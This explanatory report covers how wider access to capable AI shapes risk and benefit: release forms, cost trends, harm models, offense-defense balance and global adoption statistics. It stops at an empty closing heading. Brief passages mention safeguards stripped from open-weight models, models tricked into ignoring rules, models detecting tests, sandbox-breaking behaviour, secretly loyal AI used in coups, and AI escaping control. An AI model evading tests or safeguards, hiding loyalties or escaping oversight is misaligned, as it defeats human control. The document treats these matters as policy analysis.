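# Wider public access to capable AI and its effects on risk and benefit

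## What wider access to AI means

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge collections of text and can then write, translate, answer questions and produce working computer code. Most people encounter them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. In April 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, argued in *Power to the people* that these models had spread in the opposite direction to earlier inventions. He wrote that electricity, computers, flight, the internet and GPS went first to governments or armies, then to companies and finally to individuals. Language models reached individuals almost at once and, in his view, did more for them than for companies or governments. His evidence was mostly about ChatGPT's reach. It had 400 million weekly users, cost little or nothing and needed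 only a web browser. These facts don't measure benefit, and the essay gives no figures for what individuals or organisations gained.

Karpathy gave three reasons why organisations had gained less than individuals. First, a language model in 2025 had passable knowledge of almost every field but was not reliably expert in any. A company already employs engineers, lawyers and analysts, so the model makes it a little better at work it could already do, while a person who is expert in one thing at most can use the model to write an app or get through a legal document without hiring anyone. Second, organisations have harder problems, because they must deal with old software, security rules, privacy law and regulators, and have so little room for error that an employee can lose their job over one invented fact. Third, large organisations change slowly because of habit, internal politics and the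 cost of retraining staff.

The argument about passable knowledge holds only while models stay shallow. In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, launched a model named Claude Fable 5 and relayed a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had taken one day to make a change across 50 million lines of code, which would have taken a team over two months by hand. This is one customer's account in a launch announcement, but only an organisation has that much code to change. Karpathy was still enthusiastic about what one person could do. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted, his examples for the same model were dashboards, single-use apps and giant research projects, but these are a programmer's examples and weak evidence about the average user.

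Karpathy also said the claim would fail once money can buy a dramatically better model, because large organisations will then outspend individuals, and rich families will outspend poor ones. In 2025 a billionaire used the same GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, as everyone else, and spending more did not buy a better one. Bigger training runs, letting a model work longer on each problem, and running many copies at once all make such a gap more likely. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes it less likely by moving much of the stronger model's ability into a small, cheap model.

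The signs from 2026 are mixed. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its ordinary subscriptions for two weeks and planned to charge by use after that, until it had the capacity to include the model again. In November its successor, Fable 5.2, cost $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens, as TechRadar reported in *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. A faster mode cost double. Everyone faced the same price, so wealth affected how much people could use the model rather than who could use it. In one demonstration, more than 1,000 agents (copies of the model that work through a task on their own) spent eight days building an operating system, and few individuals could pay for work on that scale.

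### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Karpathy's claim is about who uses AI. Companies often call wider use "democratising AI", but Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found four different aims behind the phrase.

Democratising use means that more people can use AI, through lower prices, simpler interfaces or, in some regions, a working internet connection. Democratising development means that more people can build and adapt AI systems. Developers can help by sharing models, computing power or tools that need no programming. More than 1,000 volunteers around the world, for example, built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising profits means distributing them more widely through taxation, philanthropy or a "windfall clause", a firm's binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever reach something like 1% of world output. Democratising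 governance means giving more people influence over what companies may build, who may use it and on what terms. Methods include legislation, public hearings and assemblies of citizens drawn by lot.

These aims can conflict. The standard example is the image generator Stable Diffusion, which its developer, Stability AI, let anyone download and modify in 2022, widening both use and development. The company's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, defended the choice as trust in the community over control by a "centralised, unelected entity". But the model could also produce fake and damaging images of real people, who had no say in its release. Seger pointed out in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?* that a single unelected company had made the decision to release it to everybody.

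Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence over the other three. They argue that access has democratic value only when the people it affects consent to it, and democracies regularly vote for restrictions, such as speed limits and controls on medicines. The weak point is the process for obtaining that consent. Seger and colleagues concede that national institutions bind only their own countries, while a downloadable model can cross borders in minutes. Where no process covers everyone affected, the principle doesn't settle whether a particular model should be released, and the developer decides by default. They also prefer the term "broad accessibility" when that is all people mean, but this advice has not caught on. In April 2026 OpenAI used "democratized access" for a programme that checks customers' identities before giving them advanced cybersecurity tools, according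 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

### Forms of access

What a user can do with a model depends mainly on who holds its weights, the numbers learned in training that turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power (compute) can run and alter the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through a service that the developer or its partners run. Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans.

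In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) describes the options between total secrecy and total openness as a gradient. Six forms of access cover most cases.

| Form of access | What the user can do | What the developer can still monitor, change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Outsiders can do nothing, and may not know that the model exists | Everything |
| Vetted access | Approved people or organisations use the model, often with fewer safeguards | Can verify identities, log use, limit the permitted tasks and revoke approval |
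| Public app | Anyone eligible types requests and reads the answers | Can monitor and filter requests, replace the model, ban users or close the service |
| Programming interface (API) | Developers build the model into other software and, on some services, train it further | Can do all of that and cap the number of requests, but knows less about the final use |
| Open weights | Anyone can download, run, alter and pass on the model, and strip out its safeguards | Can publish a new version, but cannot see private use or recall copies |
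| Full release of weights, data and code | Anyone can also study the training data and try to reproduce the model | No more than with open weights |

The order is rough because the number of people who may use a model doesn't determine how much they can do with it. Solaiman treats vetting as something a developer can add to an app, an API or even a download, and vetted users can often do more with a model than the public can. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The default model has standard safeguards. Verified defenders get looser safeguards for work such as analysing malicious software or checking that a security fix works. People authorised to test a system by attacking it get a still more permissive version, with stronger verification and tighter account controls. Anthropic sells one underlying model under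 two names. In Fable, the public version, separate AI systems detect risky requests, such as those about hacking or biology, and pass them to an older model. Anthropic lifts some of those restrictions in Mythos, the version for approved organisations.

A developer that runs the model on its own machines can keep adjusting it after release. Anthropic keeps records of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. It can also loosen or tighten its filters for every user at once. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the version before it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The developer can also switch the model off, a risk that a business avoids by running its own copy of an open-weight model.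 In 2026, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before restoring it.

A developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any time, but it cannot close an open one, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, observes that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which stops many casual users but not a determined one who finds a copy elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version of an open model, but it cannot make anyone install it.

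People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Meta's Llama models, for example, have restrictive licences and come without their training code. Full release, as with BLOOM or the models of the volunteer group EleutherAI, lets researchers search the training data for the origin of a fault. In principle it also lets others rebuild the model, though few could afford to rebuild a leading one, since these cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

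### Available but out of reach

A model that anyone may download can still be useless to most people. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability, meaning that the developer has released all or part of a model, from accessibility, meaning that a particular person has what they need to use it. The obstacles it describes are largely hardware, skill and language.

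Among the costs of running a large AI model, hardware is the easiest to estimate. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes of memory at their original precision. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for this work, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 in early 2025. A user needed eleven chips to load the model and a twelfth to handle the longest inputs. Together, these cost about $300,000, excluding servers and electricity. Storing the weights at half the precision reduced the minimum to eight chips, or $200,000. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, needed about $256,000 worth of chips. Retraining all of the Llama model's weights takes roughly four times as much memory as loading them.

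There are cheaper ways to use an open-weight model, each with a drawback. A user can rent machines by the hour, but must know how to set them up. A user can pay a company that already runs the model, but that company can monitor, limit or cut off the service, much as the developer of a closed model can. A user can also choose a smaller model. DeepSeek's distilled versions include one that runs on a personal computer, but it is less capable than the original. Most people therefore can't privately run an open-weight model that performs near the top of the field.

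Using downloaded model weights takes skill even when the hardware is free, because they come without a chat interface and someone has to configure the software around them. Models also support only some languages, although Karpathy wrote that they speak anyone's native language. Solaiman and colleagues list eight languages for Llama 3.1 and about seventy for DeepSeek v3, out of several thousand in the world, and answers may not be good even in a listed language. Some hosted services also exclude whole countries.

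These barriers also hinder criminals. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining these models takes substantial compute and expertise. But the protection is only partial, because one capable group can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy with people who could not have removed them themselves.

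### From GPT-2 to 2026

Developers have moved back and forth between these forms since 2019, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months to study misuse before releasing each larger version. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API and launched ChatGPT as a public app. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. A week later the weights were on a public file-sharing network, and Meta went on to offer later versions for open download. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. That August, OpenAI released its first open-weight models since GPT-2, which the OECD called a significant shift for a company that had championed closed models. In 2026, Anthropic first limited its strongest model to selected software defenders,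 then in June sold a version with safeguards to the public. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

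## Theories of how access changes harm and benefit

Open-weight models can follow the best closed ones partly because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a theory of how falling costs affect rich and poor developers, and explains how access can widen while the leaders pull further ahead.

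### The access effect and the performance effect

Training gets cheaper because chips do more calculations per dollar and better methods need fewer calculations for the same result. Calculations per dollar on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and the number of calculations needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together these trends cut the cost of a given result in image recognition by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

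In the notation of Pilz and colleagues, a developer who invests *i* dollars gets *f*ₕ(*i*) calculations, which produce a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions rise over time, so the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls and more people can afford it. This is called the access effect. The performance a developer gets from a fixed investment also rises, which is called the performance effect.

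Suppose the cost of training a given model falls threefold a year and a leading company spends $100 million on a training run today. Four years later, the same result costs about $1.2 million. A firm with $10 million can afford it after just over two years, while an individual with $10,000 has to wait more than eight years. If the leading company spends $100 million again in year four, it gets a model that would have cost $8.1 billion at the start. Individuals can therefore gain every year and still fall further behind the richest organisations, as Karpathy feared.

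In practice, leaders increase their lead faster than this because they keep raising their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders also keep their best methods secret. Their advantage shrinks only where extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget would barely improve them. But in a direct contest, such as share trading or a lawsuit, even a slight lead can decide who wins.

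Likewise, the biggest spenders will usually reach dangerous abilities first, and others will follow as costs fall. There are two important exceptions. Publishing or stealing a model's weights spares everyone else the cost of training, so the ability spreads at once. Some specialised models also need little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and a government that monitored only the largest training runs would miss them.

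### A simple model of expected harm

The number of people who can use a model is only one influence on the harm it does. A simple model multiplies four terms:

expected harm = number of users × share who intend harm × share of those whom the model makes capable × damage each does after defence

The third term leaves out people who could have done the harm anyway. "After defence" means the damage that filters, engineers, doctors or police cannot prevent or repair. The table covers one year of access for two groups, and all its figures are invented.

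| | 10,000 vetted users | 1 billion public users |
|---|---|---|
| Share who intend harm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Share of those whom the model makes capable | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected number of newly capable attackers | 0.005 | 10 |
| Damage each does after defence | $10 million | $10 million |
| **Expected harm** | **$50,000** | **$100 million** |
| Benefit per user | $10,000 | $20 |
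| **Total benefit** | **$100 million** | **$20 billion** |

Vetting lowers the share of users who intend harm, but vetted users often work with fewer safeguards, so the model makes more of the remaining attackers capable of harm. The expected harm from the average vetted user is therefore fifty times that from the average public user. Public access still does 2,000 times more harm in total because so many more people have it. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that what matters is the benefit left after accidents, misuse and disruption. By that standard, both forms of access are worthwhile here, and public access is worth far more.

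With the same numbers of users and attackers, the damage per attacker might instead be $10 billion if the model helped people make a dangerous virus rather than break into a company's network. Expected harm would then rise to $50 million for the vetted group, still less than its benefit, and to $100 billion for the public, five times the benefit.

Benefits usually grow gradually as access widens. A person who uses a model to draft a contract or learn chemistry gains a modest amount, so the total rises roughly in step with the number of users. The harm from a single user can be much larger, because it can reach many people who don't use the model. Some benefits also spread beyond users, as when someone uses a model to discover a drug or fix a widely used program.

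Restrictions also reduce benefit and risk by different proportions when a single attack would do most of the damage. With a billion public users and ten expected attackers, at least one attack is practically certain. Cutting access to 100 million users would remove 90% of the benefit but only a little over a third of the risk, because the chance of an attack would still be 63%. For the 10,000 vetted users, the chance is 0.5%, so only a severe restriction does much to reduce the risk of this sort of harm.

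The model treats the four terms as independent, but one person who shares a copy of an AI system that lacks safeguards can make many others capable, and wider access also equips defenders, which lowers the damage. The model also omits accidents and the possibility that the developer or an approved user is the main danger.

No one knows the true inputs either. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Car insurers can estimate probabilities from past accidents, and poker players can calculate them from the rules, but forecasters of AI risk can do neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If each of the two shares in the public column could be ten times too high or too low, expected harm could be anywhere from $1 million to $10 billion. People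 can use the model to identify which term they disagree about, but not to forecast the harm from a real release.

### When shared knowledge helps attackers or defenders

Much of the argument is about the last term, the damage that remains after defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research reduces or increases misuse. It followed the dispute over OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed ideas from computer security. People who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker, allow time for a fix and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this custom suited software but might not suit AI.

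Attackers gain from a publication only if they can use the knowledge and couldn't have obtained it otherwise. Publication therefore most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who is in this zone depends on what a developer publishes. A new scientific idea helps strong research teams, whereas model weights help people who couldn't have paid for the training.

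Access to dangerous knowledge helps defenders if it leads to a remedy they can distribute cheaply. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Some viruses have no vaccine, so knowing how to make such a virus does little to help defenders. The blueprint for a centrifuge that enriches uranium is even less useful to them, because it doesn't help anyone build better shelters against nuclear weapons.

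Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be hard to defend against because it often exploits ordinary social habits. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and the victim trusted the familiar voice. Trusting familiar voices is a useful habit that no software update can change. Automatic detection also has limits. In tests of Grover, a model that writes fake news, once a detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to catch.

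They tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. This judgement covers only security and leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of openness. It also applies less well to models that find software flaws, because defenders can often fix the software.

For that case, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a formula. A program has *N* hidden flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*. If each side searches independently, the expected number of flaws that only the attackers know is:

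*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

If a program has ten flaws and attackers and defenders each find one, attackers can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws. If each side finds five, attackers can expect 2.5. The number falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and to zero if each finds all ten. Better tools for both sides thus help attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws when searches are shallow. Further improvements help defenders, because a thorough search misses few flaws. The same pattern appears in a model of an army guarding a border.

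The formula also shows the value of a head start. If attackers have found five flaws and defenders nine, attackers can expect only 0.5 usable flaws instead of 2.5. This supports giving a powerful model to defenders first, if they use the time well.

These results rest on the generous assumptions that nobody adds new flaws and that finding a flaw is as good as fixing it. A hospital that can't update its equipment stays exposed to known flaws, and a published fix can show attackers where to look. On the other hand, AI tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour defenders. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it applies to missile defence, and Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology, even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

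### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if defence failed altogether. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He argues that governments could have banned nuclear physics, but students would have rediscovered the method and a few people would have used it.

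His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- No institution can reliably solve global problems that need cooperation.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

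Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

The model of expected harm is based on the argument that even if only a tiny share of a very large population would cause mass harm, that share still includes some people. The number of people needed to cause a catastrophe depends on the weapon. If almost anyone could build a bomb that destroys a city, hundreds of people might each use one. A virus that took five semi-skilled people a year to make could be just as dangerous if a single release could kill billions, because only one group would have to succeed.

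Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that nobody had shown him a data series in which small groups became able to do more damage over time. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the danger is already growing, but a weaker one to the hypothesis itself, since a single discovery could confirm it without any earlier trend. However, the hypothesis sets no date, so no run of safe years could refute it. Hanson also objected that laws written for extreme cases tend to be bad.

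The remedy is at least as controversial. Bostrom argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require real-time surveillance of everyone and much stronger global governance. Whoever ran such a system could use it to establish a tyranny. Bostrom also describes dangers that don't come from widespread access, such as a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first. Keeping that weapon from the public wouldn't stop a state from striking first.

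Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any AI model comes close to being a black ball in the case of biological weapons. They point out that information about such weapons is already online, and that controls on materials and equipment work whether or not the attacker used AI. If they are right, a model gives few additional people the ability to make these weapons. But their comparison with the internet is much weaker if a model can also supply the practical skill that written instructions don't teach.

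### Marginal risk and the problem of small steps

Assessing a model's marginal risk means comparing the model with what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this comparison into a six-step framework for open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists the steps in order. Phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into giving up passwords, is a convenient example.

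1. **Specify the threat.** A criminal uses an open-weight model to write personalised emails to a company's staff.
2. **Assess the existing risk without open models.** Criminals can already write such emails themselves or use a closed chatbot.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** Email filters, browser warnings and staff training stop many attacks.
4. **Provide evidence of the added risk.** A trial could compare how many employees fall for emails written with the model and without it.
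5. **Assess how hard the added risk is to defend against.** A filter that looks for malicious links works no matter who wrote the email.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The result may depend on how skilled the criminals are and how many emails they send.

Using the framework, Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Researchers often disagreed because they had studied different steps. For example, a study that shows a model giving dangerous instructions does not address step 2 unless it also checks what a search engine provides. In 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with such baselines.

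A comparison made on the day of release can also go out of date. Users can later weaken an open-weight model's safeguards, and better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still trick the model into ignoring its rules. Tse and colleagues also note that leading models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. They recommend deciding in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation.

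A deeper objection is that small increases add up. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that increases the number of capable attackers by 10%. Each can truthfully say that its own release changed little, but together the releases multiply the number by about 2.6. Two developers can also each excuse a release by saying that the other would have released a similar model anyway. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

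That question is useful to a government or an industry body, which can set a rule for everyone. It is less useful to a single developer whose rivals have already released equivalent models, because holding back would deny people the benefits and prevent almost no harm. A regulator could deal with both problems by comparing each model with the latest alternatives and also with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year. The fixed baseline would show the accumulated change that a comparison with the latest alternatives misses.

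### Restricted access and concentrated power

The dangers discussed so far come from one user among many. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the opposite danger, in which a few people have abilities that everyone else lacks. They believe that leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

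"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three things that would make a coup more likely. The first is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader. Human soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, so a leader who can replace them needs fewer people's consent. The second is a hard-to-detect secret loyalty that someone has built into an AI system. The third is exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. This could happen if one company got ahead of all the others, or if a few people inside the leading company kept its best system to themselves.

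The post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026) applies the argument to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for approved organisations. It warns that someone with an exceptional hacking model could disable or take over autonomous weapons during a constitutional crisis. This could happen only if armed forces had deployed such weapons widely and the model could break into many of them at once. The scenario therefore describes where restricted access could lead and is not evidence that any current restriction has made a coup more likely.

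To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the strongest models with several independent groups, checking the models for secret loyalties and enforcing rules on how the company's own staff use them. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures would make it harder for one group to act alone, and the number of people using the strongest models could stay small.

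Publishing a model's weights would only partly close the gap between AI companies and the public. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips could still run far more copies of the model than a citizen could, and it may have a better model that it hasn't released. Open weights help outsiders inspect a model and build alternatives, which reduces dependence on one supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when many products rely on the same model, a security flaw in it exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread among machines that ran Microsoft Windows.

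### Using the delay

A middle position between permanent restriction and immediate release treats delay as time to prepare. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, set it out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that advanced AI could help terrorists cause catastrophic harm. But she doubts that governments can keep a particular ability scarce for long, because an ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would then have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

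Toner calls the time between a dangerous ability first appearing and its becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use this time for what Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call adaptation, meaning steps that reduce the harm from a given level of access. For cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the operators of power and water systems and building the newest AI into defensive software. For biological attacks, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses.

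She describes two ways to lengthen the window. Developers can delay the open release of new abilities, or researchers can forecast a dangerous ability earlier, so that work starts sooner. Forecasting matters because the window is useless until someone notices the danger, and developers can miss an ability that users later discover.

Whether the window is long enough depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose the window lasts six months, which is within the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cybersecurity. A software company that needs two months to repair its product would finish four months before the ability spreads. A hospital that needs three years to replace old equipment would be exposed for two and a half years afterwards. The middle position is therefore most convincing where one organisation can fix a problem for everyone, and least convincing where thousands must act separately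 or no remedy exists.

In the invented example of a billion users, delaying public access by six months would also sacrifice $10 billion in benefits. If each attacker did $10 million of damage, the delay would avoid only $50 million in harm, far less than the benefits lost. If each did $10 billion, the delay would avoid $50 billion in harm, but release would then still do more harm than good unless defenders had used the six months to cut the damage by more than four-fifths. A short delay therefore makes sense for severe harms that defenders can reduce quickly, but if they can't, it only postpones the decision.

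Narayanan and Kapoor put even more weight on preparation. They argue that a model often has too little information to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because the same persuasive email could be used for advertising or fraud. They would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive, using tools such as email filters and checks on orders for dangerous materials. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accept that restricting advanced models might help in the short run, but they expect the delay to last a few months at most. A defence based mainly on restriction could also fail if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models.

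Kapoor and Narayanan's remedy depends on governments getting many bodies to work together to give schools, hospitals and small public agencies money and expert help. Governments have done this badly, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for competence at it. They also admit that restricting a few companies looks easier, because a president can do it alone. A cheaper training method would also make their approach harder by shortening the time available to prepare.

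Toner acknowledges that preparation could fail. New techniques could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, and very fast progress could bring several threats at once. She also limits her argument to people who misuse AI. She is much less confident that society could adapt in time to an AI system that escaped human control.

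## Usage records and surveys of who uses AI

In the simple model of expected harm, the number of users is the easiest term to measure, but published figures range from under a fifth of people to more than half. Microsoft, which regularly publishes a worldwide estimate, found that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026). That is roughly a billion of the about 5.3 billion people in that age group. The rate was 28.8% in the Global North (rich, industrialised countries) and 16.2% in the Global South (developing countries).

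### The gap between rich and poor countries

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the earlier figures. The first two periods in the table are half-years and the last two are quarters.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
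| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) warned of a widening divide because use was growing almost twice as fast in the North as in the South, measured in percentage points. Relative to its starting level, use grew at nearly the same rate in both, by 26% in the North and 24% in the South over the whole period, and slightly faster in the South in the latest quarter. Working-age people in the North have been about 1.8 times as likely to use AI throughout, so in relative terms the South is not catching up but has hardly fallen further behind.

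Part of the gap comes from unequal internet access. In 2024, 90.1% of people in the North were online, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing Microsoft's rates for early 2026 by these slightly older shares suggests that about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South used AI, which reduces the ratio from 1.8 to 1.3. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Microsoft's figures, examines the 15 countries with the lowest internet access among those for which it had separate estimates. On average, 23% of people online in these countries used AI, compared with 20% in the other countries studied. In Zambia, 12% of the working-age population used AI, but 34% of those online did.

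They concluded that the main obstacle in these countries is a lack of access rather than a lack of interest. This is plausible, but people already online in a poor country tend to be richer and better educated than those who aren't, so the next people to connect may use AI less. The calculation can also produce strange results. It puts use among Burundi's internet users at 55%, higher than in France, because it divides an average for East Africa by Burundi's very small online population.

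### How computer records become a population estimate

Microsoft starts with telemetry, the usage records that Windows computers send back to the company when their owners allow it. Misra and colleagues turn these into a national estimate by multiplying three numbers:

share of people using AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer or tablet × adjustment for phones

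For the first number, Microsoft leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, since they probably do most things on another device. It then counts how many of the rest visited any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Where unusually few people share their records, Microsoft blends the country's figure with the world average. Suppose 40% of the observed users in a country use AI, the world average is 20%, and people there share their records at half the usual rate. Microsoft weights the two figures equally and uses 30%. This adjustment mostly affects parts of Europe, and it makes countries with high use look closer to the world average than they are.

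For the second, Microsoft estimates how many computers and tablets each country has per working-age person. It rescales the results so that the country with the fewest devices gets 0.1 and one near the top gets 1. Misra and colleagues set the minimum at 0.1 because lower values would have produced unrealistically low estimates. The figures for the poorest countries therefore depend partly on an assumption about how low they could plausibly be.

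The phone adjustment matters most where few people own computers. Microsoft assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide their other web use. Suppose the first two steps estimate that 15% of people use AI on a computer, and phones carry 1.2 times as much web traffic as computers. The estimate for phones is then 18%. Some people use both, so Microsoft treats computer use and phone use of AI as independent and subtracts the expected overlap, 15% of 18%, or 2.7 points. The final figure is 30.3%. But people who use ChatGPT on a computer are more likely than other people to use it on a phone. If everyone in the first group were also in the second, the true figure would be only 18%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence may lead to a slight overestimate, but the error could be larger in a country that relies on phones.

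The method also leaves out children under 15, adults over 64, people who run a downloaded model on their own machines, and people who use AI inside another program without visiting one of the listed services. It mainly measures use of public apps and shows very little about open-weight models or APIs. *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, an article on the Polish business site Forsal.pl, points out that the method also doesn't measure how much anyone uses AI, because a single visit counts the same as daily use.

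China is the largest uncertainty. Microsoft has limited records there, and the list of 19 services does not include Doubao, the chatbot of the Chinese company ByteDance. Microsoft put Chinese use at 16.4% in early 2026, while official Chinese statistics had put it much higher, according to Forsal.pl. Microsoft plans to count more services in its next report and expects China's rate in particular to rise, according to *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* on the Finnish electronics site ETN. China has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age people, so if its true rate were double Microsoft's estimate, the gap between North and South would shrink by almost four points, or nearly a third. A sudden narrowing in the next report could therefore come from better counting rather than a change in behaviour.

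OpenAI's records offer a rough check on Microsoft's world total. Using those records, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) counted 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in July 2025 in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Microsoft's rate for the first half of that year implies about 800 million users of all AI services, or about 650 million outside China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. The ChatGPT count can exceed 650 million because some people have two accounts and some are outside Microsoft's age range, so the two numbers are compatible and give little reason to think that Microsoft's total is far too high.

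### Why other figures are higher

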